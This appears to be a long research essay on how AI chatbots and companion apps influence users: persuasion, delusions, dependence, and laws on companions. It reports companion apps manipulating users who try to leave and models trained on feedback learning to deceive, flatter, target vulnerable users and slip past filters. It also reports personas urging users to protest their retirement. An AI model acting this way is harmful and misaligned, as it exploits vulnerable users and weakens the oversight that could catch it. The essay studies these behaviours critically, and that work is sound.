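How people respond to AI persuasion has been easier to study in those who are not ill. In the largest experiment, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. Conversations changed opinions more than reading a message did. Among some participants who had talked to GPT-4o and were surveyed again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original change remained. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

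Tailoring the arguments to each person in the experiment added little to their persuasiveness. This conflicts with a common worry about personalised persuasion. Lachman (2026) supports that worry in an opinion piece, *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, where he says personalised content is 65% more persuasive. He does not explain where the figure comes from, and the experiment is much better evidence. But the models in the experiment had only a few facts about each participant, whereas a companion may have two years of things a user has confided.

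Models can also talk people out of false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person explained the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, and GPT-4 Turbo answered those points over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was just as large two months later.

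So a model can show a person outside evidence they have never seen, which is the opposite of what a closed group does. But it did that because the researchers told it to. In a follow-up in early 2026, Costello and colleagues recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed GPT-4o to argue for or against it. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and people rated it more favourably when it argued for the theory. A later corrective conversation undid the new beliefs. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the theories.

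Whether the model leads the user or follows them therefore depends on how it is instructed. In a long, friendly chat with no instructions to lead, a sycophantic model tends to follow the user, which makes it a poor source of correction for people who need one. In 2025 experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues, people also saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as biased, so a user looking for the more objective adviser might well choose the sycophantic one.

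The success with conspiracy theories seems unlikely to carry over to delusions. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that doesn't change in the face of conflicting evidence, and contradicting one often fails. Mehta and colleagues did not examine what happened when the chatbots in their logs refused to agree or corrected the user. Correction seems most promising while the person is still asking whether the idea could be true.

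### How common such cases are

Nobody knows how often a chatbot causes or worsens a delusion. The most cited figure is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages, which would be 560,000 of its about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI defined these signs with clinicians' help and used software to search conversations for them. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in the method can alter the result a great deal. For example, if the software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, most of the 0.07% would be mistakes.

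The estimate also counts people who seem unwell, whatever the cause. Roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, which is several times the rate OpenAI found. Many of the people OpenAI counted would presumably have been ill without ChatGPT, and other ill people may have used it without mentioning anything the software could detect. The number shows how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT each week, which is a good reason to care how it answers them, but it is weak evidence of how many it has harmed.

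Moore and colleagues mention a review of a large sample of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. This is probably an undercount, because chatbot use would appear in the notes only if the patient brought it up or the psychiatrist asked. An analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, but it did not track what the users came to believe.

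A useful estimate would compare how often heavy chatbot users and similar people who rarely use chatbots develop delusions. That comparison would be difficult because someone already in the early stages of psychosis may start talking to a chatbot all night.

### Influence that nobody else hears

Guests at a Unification Church workshop all heard the same lectures. Any of them could object or describe the lectures to a journalist, and Barker and Galanti could sit in and take notes. A conversation with a chatbot usually has only one human witness, who may be the person least able to tell that something is wrong. Lachman points out that societies often rely on public outcry and the press to expose false political advertising. Those checks can't work if each person receives a different message that nobody else sees.

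He goes too far in saying that nobody monitors these conversations. OpenAI could produce its estimate only because its software reads them, and chat logs have become central evidence in lawsuits. But the company has a commercial interest in what it finds, and the people who know the user well enough to notice a change can't see the conversations. A worried sister might see that her brother is sleeping less and talking about physics. She wouldn't know that a chatbot had told him forty times that week that he was a genius, so she could hardly argue with the claim.

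Secrecy also limits the research, because people who still believe their chatbot have no reason to volunteer their logs. The 19 people whose logs are available handed over very embarrassing conversations, and only after they or their families realised that something had gone wrong.

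## Whether an AI can create dependence and make leaving hard

Someone who stops trusting a chatbot can delete it, but that is harder if she relies on it for something she can't easily get elsewhere. A controlling husband can make his wife depend on his income by talking her out of her job, but a chatbot doesn't have that power over its user's circumstances. It would have to become her main source of comfort or advice, and then make her feel bad about leaving.

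### Reliance, attachment and overreliance

A nurse who talks to an AI companion after every night shift relies on it, and if she misses it on a weekend without a phone signal, she is also attached to it. Nguyen and colleagues don't consider reliance or attachment a problem in itself. They reserve the term "overreliance" for problems such as being unable to stop opening the app at work.

It is hard to say when reliance on an AI companion becomes overreliance. In research on decision aids, overreliance means accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong, which researchers can check, but comfort has no right answer to check against. Nguyen and colleagues therefore define overreliance by the kind of reliance rather than the amount, so a person who chats for three hours a day may be fine while another who chats for ten minutes is not.

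A user's behaviour alone also can't show that a product created the dependence. A man who tells Replika that he has nobody else may already have been isolated when he downloaded it.

### What the donated conversations contain

Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance in real chats. An earlier survey had reached 303 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, 167 of whom agreed to donate their data. After excluding people who sent only screenshots and 41 transcripts of role-played stories, the researchers had 114 conversations from 110 people. Three to five annotators read each conversation and marked every user message showing any of 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance. They also checked for 35 kinds of harm, recording a harm if the text linked it to the relationship with the AI.

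At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' 12,726 messages. Five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed any of these behaviours, so most people showed them only occasionally.

The table lists the most common behaviours and the three that come closest to isolation or an inability to stop. The percentages are computed from the published counts.

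| Behaviour | Conversations | Share of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a real companion with a life of its own | 58 | 51% |
| Sharing private matters | 35 | 31% |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 | 19% |
| Depending on it for comfort | 16 | 14% |
| Letting it judge the user's feelings or relationships | 13 | 11% |
| Claiming that it alone can meet the user's needs | 5 | 4% |
| Saying there is no need to talk to others | 5 | 4% |
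| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1% |

The 63.2% figure depends heavily on the mildest behaviour. One person was counted for asking the AI about its "life as a spy", which sounds more like play than dependence. The behaviours that would worry a friend were rare, but transcripts can miss some of them, because a user who opens the app 30 times a day or cancels dinner to stay in and chat may never mention it.

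Most of the relationships also seem to have been short. Only 63 of the donors sent files with usable dates. Half of those histories spanned no more than about two and a half hours, which would have left little time for dependence to develop. The average was 92 days because a few people had talked to their companions for a very long time.

Annotators found harm in 12 conversations (10.5%), most often negative emotions, followed by dependency and anger. One woman told her companion that it had helped keep her alive and that she felt guilty for not making enough time for it. Another relied on the AI's advice about her boyfriend and said she would hold it responsible if they broke up and things went badly. A man who had just discovered that his wife of 20 years was unfaithful became furious when Replika responded by asking his name. His distress was real, but it came from the chatbot's poor response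 rather than from dependence on it.

Nguyen and colleagues report that harm often occurred alongside dependence and deference, but that overreliance did not necessarily lead to harm. They do not claim that one caused the other, or that the behaviours reliably predict harm. Some of the overlap probably arises because long conversations have more room for both, and because dependence is counted as both a behaviour and a harm. Emotional dependence coincided with a harm 25 times, and in 11 of these the harm was dependency.

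The researchers also tested whether a company could detect overreliance automatically. Open language models recognised 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well, on test sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. They missed every example of the other two, compulsive return and statements that the user needed no one else, which are presumably the ones a company would most want to catch. Such monitoring would also mean constantly reading people's most intimate conversations. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could reuse the results to increase engagement. It could also use them to sell more to its most dependent customers.

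### How companion apps answer a goodbye

An AI that resists when its user tries to leave would be a clearer sign of manufactured dependence. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied such resistance in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to software. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, rising to over half in some of the longest.

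They then tried six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and announced that it was leaving. After 200 goodbyes per app, two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative:

- PolyBuzz: 59%
- Talkie: 57%
- Replika: 31%
- Character.AI: 26.5%
- Chai: 13.5%
- Flourish: none

The widely quoted average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish. Over all six apps it is 31%.

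De Freitas and colleagues sorted the replies into six tactics. The companion might protest that the user was leaving too soon, claim that being left would hurt it, or press the user to answer a question. It might also offer a reason to stay, such as a selfie it had just taken, or carry on as if the user had not said goodbye. In the most extreme replies, it described physically holding the user back, for example by grabbing an arm.

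To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. They then used a pop-up to tell participants that the required time was over and to have them send a goodbye. Jessie answered either neutrally or with one of five manipulative replies based on those from the apps, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

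In a separate experiment on how the tactics might harm a company, 1,137 people read one short exchange with a fictional app and rated how inclined they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100. The table combines the results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
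| Leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Hurt at being left | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Something to miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The most effective was the remark that Jessie wanted to say one more thing before they left. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages. The same reply kept people about 82 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye.

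Curiosity explained much of the effect of that remark. Anger helped explain the extra messages that the other replies produced, since some people stayed just long enough to tell Jessie off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect of any of the replies. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, often politely. When Jessie pleaded with one participant, they reassured it that it had been enough and told it to take care.

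The neutral reply makes the effect of the manipulative replies look larger than it is. It wished people a calm and peaceful day, which closes a conversation, while each manipulative reply left something to respond to. A friendly question, such as whether they had enjoyed the chat, might also have kept some people talking for another minute. Human hosts also urge departing guests to stay, and people don't usually think worse of them for it.

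The experiments also provide limited evidence about dependence, because the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes and said goodbye when a pop-up prompted them to. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, which fits the idea that curiosity doesn't require a relationship. But someone who has talked to a companion for two years might respond much more strongly when it expresses pain, and guilt might then matter as well.

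The audit is better evidence that apps behave this way. However, on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose from popular characters, many of which users write, so a character that grabs the user's arm may come from someone's romantic fiction. That explanation is less likely for Replika's 31%, because Replika offers a single companion that the company presents as caring.

Flourish, the app that gave no manipulative replies, is a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It sold no premium extras at the time. Its record proves that an app can let users leave without manipulating them. But Flourish differs from the other apps in many ways, so its business model may not be the reason.

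### What the tactics cost the company

Some manipulative replies would apparently drive customers away, which would give companies a reason to remove them. People who read the restraint reply or the reply about being hurt were much more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, and they agreed more strongly that the company deserved to be sued. Some participants in the earlier experiment had complained about Jessie on Reddit unprompted. One called it "possessive and clingy", and another compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

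People who read the remark about one more thing were no more inclined to quit or complain than those who read a neutral goodbye, even though the remark was the most effective at keeping people from leaving. Participants rated a single exchange with a fictional app, so their answers may not predict what paying customers do. But the answers suggest that customers will object to the crude tactics and not to the most effective one.

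### How training could produce this without a plan

De Freitas and colleagues do not establish where the behaviour comes from. Someone may have written instructions to keep users talking, or it may have come from training without anyone asking for it.

Suppose a company trains its AI companion to make conversations longer. The model's goodbyes vary, and users send more messages after the ones that happen to mention one more thing. Training makes those goodbyes more likely, until the model uses them regularly. This can happen without anyone knowing why they prolong conversations, and without the model wanting anything.

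Much depends on what the company measures. If a user spends *m* minutes a day with the companion, and *h* is the chance on any day that he quits for good, the time he can be expected to spend in total is

$$T = \frac{m}{h}$$

A user who spends 20 minutes a day with a companion and has a 1% chance of quitting each day will spend an average of 2,000 minutes with it in total. A reply that adds 82 seconds a day raises that total to about 2,140 minutes if it never drives anyone away, but lowers it to about 1,940 if it raises the daily chance of quitting to 1.1%. A company that trains its companion to lengthen each session will get the reply in both cases, while one that trains it to increase total time will get the reply only in the first. Training on total time would therefore discourage pleading and arm-grabbing, but not the appeal to curiosity.

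At least one company has optimised for longer conversations. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a 2023 paper by Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, maker of the Chai app, describes the method. Their system generated several candidate replies, and a second model, trained on users' behaviour, rejected those it scored as less engaging. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies to users' goodbyes among the five apps that produced any. Perhaps the company had changed its methods by 2025, or perhaps long conversations come mostly from better stories and jokes.

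*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) is the most direct demonstration that training on user feedback can produce manipulation. Williams and Carroll had a language model play the users and rate a chatbot's answers, then trained the chatbot to earn good ratings. The settings resembled ordinary products, such as a therapy-style chat and a booking assistant. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. For example, the booking assistant learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through, because satisfied users gave better ratings.

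When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation, the models also learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest. In the best-known example, a model urged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his week. Adding safety training, or having another model filter out bad answers, helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

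This selective behaviour is hard to detect. A tester who tries a chatbot on 20 randomly chosen users has a 67% chance of including none of the vulnerable 2%, and with 100 users the chance is still 13%. De Freitas and colleagues' simulated user made casual small talk, so an app that pressured only lonely people to stay could have passed their audit.

All the users in Williams and Carroll's experiments were programs, and the researchers made some of them easy to exploit. Real people may notice more, or take offence. Since then, OpenAI's GPT-4o update has shown that user ratings can help push a commercial product toward flattery. Researchers studying real Claude conversations also found that users rated potentially disempowering replies more highly than others. No comparable public evidence shows a commercial chatbot learning to single out its vulnerable users. A company could check for this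 by comparing how its model treats dependent and independent users before and after each round of training.

### When a companion disappears

When the companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks studied its users' reactions. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of her study, users described the shutdown as the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. De Freitas and colleagues mention a similar reaction when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, although the companions remained available.

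This distress is the kind of exit cost that Zablocki thought kept people in cults. Expecting it could stop a user from leaving an AI companion, even if the companion never threatens her.

The grief doesn't show that Soulmate manufactured the dependence, because people also grieve for dogs and for friends who move abroad. To support the claim that it did, researchers would need evidence that users whose companions had pleaded with them or given them more praise grieved more than people who used a plainer product just as often. Reactions to a shutdown also come from people who were still using the app. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many users in the long run, and those who drifted away after a month were presumably not distressed.

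The shutdown shows that thousands of people can lose a companion on the same day because of a business decision, a risk that human relationships mostly lack. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that apps remind distressed users that a companion's memory or personality may change, but a company may be reluctant to send that message to someone who has just bought a year's subscription.

### How laws describe these practices

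China has the broadest rules. The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Just Security, they cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, and exempt services such as ordinary customer service and question-answering tools. A general assistant that someone uses as a girlfriend could be hard to classify, because the exemptions apply only if there is no continuing emotional interaction.

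Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes the provisions. Providers may not cater to users so much that they induce dependence and damage users' real relationships. They must let users leave easily and may not obstruct them by continuing the interaction. As far as possible, they must give advance notice before closing a service. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, adds that every user must get a reminder after each two hours of continuous use, whether or not they seem dependent.

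American states began with narrower laws. California and New York both passed laws in 2025 that require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that the companion isn't human. California requires this reminder for users the company knows to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. An earlier draft of the California bill would have barred companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, but legislators dropped that provision.

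Washington and Oregon went further in 2026, though only for minors. According to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, Washington's duties apply if the company knows that a user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) reports that Oregon's duties also apply if the company has reason to believe that a user is a minor. Washington's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table gives the wording most relevant to dependence, isolation and leaving. The Chinese wording is Latham & Watkins' translation, and Washington's comes from the bill published by the Washington State Legislature.

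| Place | Whom the rule protects | Dependence | Isolation | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | All users | No "inducing emotional dependency or addiction" | No "damaging users' real interpersonal relationships" | Providers "must not obstruct exit through continued interaction" |
| Washington | Minors | No "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | No outputs "designed to promote isolation from family or friends" | No simulated "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" |
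| Oregon | Minors | No simulated emotional dependence | | No message that "simulates emotional distress" |
| California | Minors | Reminders to take a break | | |
| New York | All users | Reminders that the companion is not human | | |

Washington's list could almost describe a controlling partner. It also covers encouraging minors to keep secrets from adults and, according to Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026), asking for money to maintain the relationship. Lawmakers had some reason to include secrecy. Alexis Hiniker, who co-wrote the study of 16 young adults and their AI partners, told Government Technology that she had seen transcripts in which chatbots told children they didn't have to tell their parents and could just talk to the chatbot.

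The wording of these laws leaves gaps, though. Washington's ban on simulated distress fits a companion that begs its user not to go, but not one that offers to say one more thing, because that offer expresses no distress, guilt or loneliness. The general ban on "manipulative engagement techniques" might still cover it. China's rule against obstructing an exit seems to fit better, if a court treats typing "I'm heading off now" as a request to leave.

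Another difficulty is that some rules depend on the company's intent. One Chinese rule forbids companies to make dependence a goal of the service, and Washington's rule on isolation covers outputs "designed" to isolate. If a chatbot learned during training to discourage friendships, the company could argue that nobody designed it to do so. That argument is harder to use against the Chinese rule on inducing dependence and Washington's rule on simulated distress, because they depend on what the chatbot does.

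Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares a draft of the Chinese rules with the laws of New York and California. She concludes that the American approach lets adults decide what relationship they want with an AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and aims to protect their real relationships. The laws of Washington and Oregon don't change that contrast much for adults. A 30-year-old in Seattle will have no specific protection from an AI companion that claims to be heartbroken when she logs off, although general consumer law might help her.

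China's penalties are small for a large company. Fines reach at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The power to halt a service and the requirement that app stores check a service's safety assessment before listing it probably matter more. In Washington, violations will count as unfair or deceptive business practices, and individuals will be able to sue (BillTrack50, 2026).

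Regulators will find the rules on how a companion responds when a user tries to leave much easier to enforce than the rules on dependence, because they can open an account, say goodbye a few hundred times and read the replies. To prove that a companion induced dependence, they would have to separate its influence from the loneliness the user already felt.

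## Whether dependent people do what an AI tells them

A person can depend on an AI companion for years and do nothing for it except keep talking. Leaders of controlling groups usually get much more from their followers, who may hand over savings, work without pay and stop speaking to their families. To judge whether an AI has comparable power, we need to know what people have given up because of what it wrote.

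In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About three-quarters later reported following its advice. But someone who takes a walk after a chatbot recommends one may have been planning to go anyway, and she gives up little by going. Cases in which people acted against their own interests or judgement are better evidence of control.

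### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their two co-authors worked elsewhere. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

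Suppose a woman asks Claude about a quarrel with her boyfriend. Claude might convince her that he is lying when he isn't. It might call him a bad person, and she might accept that judgment without asking herself what she can forgive. Or it might write a break-up message that she sends even though she would rather have talked to him.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Doctors also have the potential to disempower their patients, but they usually use their power well. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message they had sent. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

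| What the AI could distort | What counts as severe | Moderate or severe conversations analysed | Signs that it had happened, as a share of all conversations | Most common course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 7,200 | 0.048% | Escalating |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 7,883 | None found | Steady |
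| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 13,172 | 0.018% | Steady |

Among the severe kinds, potential to distort beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations. The other two each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

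Roughly 720 conversations showed signs of actual harm involving users' beliefs, and roughly 270 showed signs of actual harm involving their actions. Some users who had adopted false beliefs had ended relationships, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators, and some had lost money, but most still held the beliefs.

Many of the users who regretted their actions had sent messages that Claude wrote. In the most extensive cases, people asked Claude what to write to someone they were dating and kept coming back for the next message, sometimes for more than 100 exchanges. Claude gave them the exact wording and emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending. Some later felt that the messages had not really come from them and that they should have trusted their intuition. By then, the other person had often rejected or blocked them.

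These people did what an AI told them and it turned out badly for them, but they had asked for the script and were pursuing their own romantic aims. A cult leader who dictates a letter to a member's parents does it to keep the member, whereas Anthropic gained nothing when a user's date blocked him.

A few users seemed more submissive, calling Claude "Master", "daddy" or "guru", asking its permission for everyday decisions and declaring that it knew better than they did. Sharma and colleagues analysed 539 conversations in which users appeared to treat Claude as an authority to a moderate or severe degree. Users most often treated it as an expert or mentor. In the next most common group, the user dominated the AI, and the rating model had flagged these conversations by mistake. Some of the rest were role play, so someone who typed "I submit" may not have intended to obey offline.

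Dependence was more common, and it was moderate or severe in 3,850 conversations. Some of these users asked what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. Signs of actual harm appeared more often among people who were more dependent, more attached to Claude or more inclined to treat it as an authority. This is consistent with dependence leading to obedience, but a personal crisis could also make someone both rely on a chatbot and act rashly.

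The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received better ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that people had acted or judged against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. This makes sense because, unlike people who regret sending a text message, those who believe Claude has uncovered a plot don't know that anything went wrong and are grateful. A company that relies on such ratings will therefore miss some of the worst cases.

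Training on approval doesn't necessarily make this worse, though. The researchers tested a model that predicts people's preferences in such training. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much.

The study may undercount harm because it examined each conversation separately. Someone who followed Claude's advice, regretted it and never mentioned it again would not appear in the figures. The ratings are also imprecise. The rating model came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so rating a "severe" case as "moderate" would count as a match. The study also had no comparison group, so we can't tell what people would have done without Claude, such as whether a man who sent a disastrous scripted message would have written a worse one himself.

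### The Gavalas complaint

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, allegedly took much greater risks on the instructions of Google's chatbot, Gemini. He died by suicide on 2 October 2025, and his father Joel sued Google in March 2026. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Gavalas had turned to Gemini for comfort during a divorce and to talk about video games. He came to believe that Gemini was his conscious wife, trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport.

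In late September Gavalas went to the area in tactical gear, armed with knives. Engadget's *Gemini encouraged a man to commit suicide* reports that Gemini had sent him to a real storage facility to intercept a humanoid robot arriving by truck. His father alleges that the mission was to stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy all records and witnesses. No truck came, so nobody knows what he would have done if one had, though the headline of O'Brien's report describes him as resisting the call for mass casualties.

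The complaint also alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas that his father, who worked with him in the family business, was a "foreign intelligence asset", according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*. After the missions failed, Gemini allegedly told him that he could join it only by dying.

The accounts differ on who started the fantasy. To Vima's *Gemini said they could only be together if he killed himself*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reading of the transcripts, says Gavalas named the chatbot Xia. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, which summarises the complaint, says the chatbot began calling itself Xia after he upgraded to a newer model. NDTV's *Google's AI chatbot Gemini involved in a tragic suicide case* reports that Gavalas repeatedly steered their conversations back to the fantasy and Gemini often followed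 his lead, but also that Gemini cast him as a spy who would help it in the human world. After he switched on a voice feature in August 2025, they exchanged more than 1,000 messages in one day.

A Google spokesperson described the conversations as part of a lengthy fantasy role play, according to the AI Incident Database. Google also says Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. The Journal also reported that Gemini reminded him several times that it was a language model in a role play, according to a copy of the article in the files of the Minnesota House of Representatives. But Gemini then resumed the scenarios, according to Engadget. Someone who believes his wife is a captive AI might think her captors are forcing her to say such things.

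His father also alleges that the account triggered 38 internal flags for self-harm and violence and that nobody intervened. By April 2026 Google had not filed an answer in court, so the claims remain untested. The family would have to show that Gemini introduced the missions, or at least turned a story into instructions, and that Gavalas would not have acted on similar delusions without it. If they can show both, the case would be strong evidence that a chatbot can get someone to do something dangerous at a particular place and time. The missions would still have served no purpose of Google's, and nobody has shown that Gemini had a goal they served.

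### Spiralism

Many people have spent months promoting what their chatbots write. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), the writer Adele Lopez searched hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts by hand and found many users spreading texts from AI personas that wrote constantly about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. She calls this quasi-religious doctrine "spiralism".

Typically, a user announced in April 2025 that an AI had woken up. In May the user posted the AI's manifesto on Reddit, often describing the two of them as a "dyad". By June they had a project, such as a website, a campaign for AI rights or a discussion forum. Many users spread "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. By July some accounts posted almost nothing but AI-written text, and users pasted messages between chatbots so that two personas could converse.

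The users mostly gave up time, their earlier interests and their own voice online. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of cases led to a project, which took a lot of unpaid work. That estimate may be too high, because people who started no project posted less and were easier to miss.

Both users and models seem to have initiated these personas. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often begun with a seed prompt that someone else had posted. When she tried some of these prompts on GPT-5, about half produced a persona. But she thinks GPT-4o also produced them unprompted. People with very different interests ended up with the same themes, and some were upset to find insights they had thought were private on other people's pages, so the themes probably came largely from the model.

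Chatbot text can spread without the model having planned it. A chain letter has no goals, but it spreads because it includes instructions to copy it. In the same way, chatbot text that includes a request to pass it on will become more common than text that doesn't. Lopez thinks something like this is the most likely explanation, though she takes seriously the possibility that the personas act deliberately.

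Lopez calls the personas parasitic when they harm the user, for example by feeding false beliefs. A commenter on her post objected that many of these people may be acting out of misguided altruism. The commenter argued that someone who believes she has found a conscious being in distress would naturally campaign for it, just as Christians spread the Bible because they believe it. Lopez replied that the AI had also inflated users' sense of their own importance, and that a relationship can harm people who enter it willingly.

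The commenter is right that people's beliefs explain much of what they do, but followers of a cult leader also act on sincere beliefs. Whether the chatbot had power over its users depends on how much it contributed to their beliefs. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, asks what the comparison with parasites predicts. One prediction might be that the seeds people copy most become more common even when they don't benefit users, which researchers could check by tracking seeds over time.

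Lopez saw mainly people who post in public and had no comparison group, so her impression that heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible may be wrong. She also suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March 2025 caused the surge, because the surge began before the late April update that made the model more flattering. Her only evidence for this is the timing. By August the phenomenon was declining. Some users had already quit after the AI told them too blatant a lie, and others returned to their old interests after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

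### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Many other users resisted losing GPT-4o. Lopez credits the model with inspiring the "Keep4o" protests that brought it back in August 2025, and doubts that their success was entirely luck.

Some companions may have encouraged their users to protest. Several people interviewed by Lee and colleagues had a companion that urged them to move it to another platform. But nobody has shown that GPT-4o's messages led people to join the campaign, and users had reasons of their own. Customers have also campaigned to keep products that can't talk. In 1985 Coca-Cola brought back its old recipe after less than three months of protests.

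Most people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o gave up little beyond some time and the price of a subscription. They eventually lost when OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, but they evidently could not stop the company from reversing its decision to keep the model.

Lopez also worries that later models will learn from the campaign's success. Models train on text from the internet, so one could learn to ask its users to protest against its retirement. To test this, developers could tell a model that they are about to replace it and count how often it asks a simulated user for help.

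### Obedience without a group

A new member of a commune sees people obeying the leader before he asks her to do anything. They get up at five and hand over their wages, so she learns that this is normal. If she misses a meeting, someone asks where she was, and if she leaves, she loses everybody she lives with. A chatbot can't surround its user with a community like this, although it can describe one.

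Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s suggest that obedience depends heavily on what other people do. Milgram had an experimenter order volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. In the best-known version, 65% continued to the highest level. When two actors posing as participants refused to go on, only 10% of volunteers continued to the highest level. When someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer only helped with the procedure, 37 out of 40 continued to the end.

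Milgram's volunteers were less obedient when the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Only about a fifth continued to the highest shock level, and some lied to him and gave weaker shocks than he had ordered. Similarly, a chatbot usually can't check whether its user has done what it told her. But the volunteers had only just met the experimenter. Someone who has confided in a companion every night for two years might obey it more readily, or feel guiltier about lying to it.

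Being alone with a chatbot can also make a person more obedient, because nobody else is there to refuse first. A commune member who has doubts may notice that another member looks doubtful too. Gavalas seems to have had nobody with him on his mission who might have asked why the truck was late.

Online communities can do part of what a high-demand group does. In spiralist forums, members see others publish manifestos and can follow guides to preserving a persona. They also get titles, such as "Flamebearer", that they would lose by leaving. Lopez found that ordinary forums quickly removed members' posts, which often prompted them to found their own forums, where they met less disagreement. Some members post mainly what their chatbots write, so when a newcomer seems to get approval from many people, some of it may come from software.

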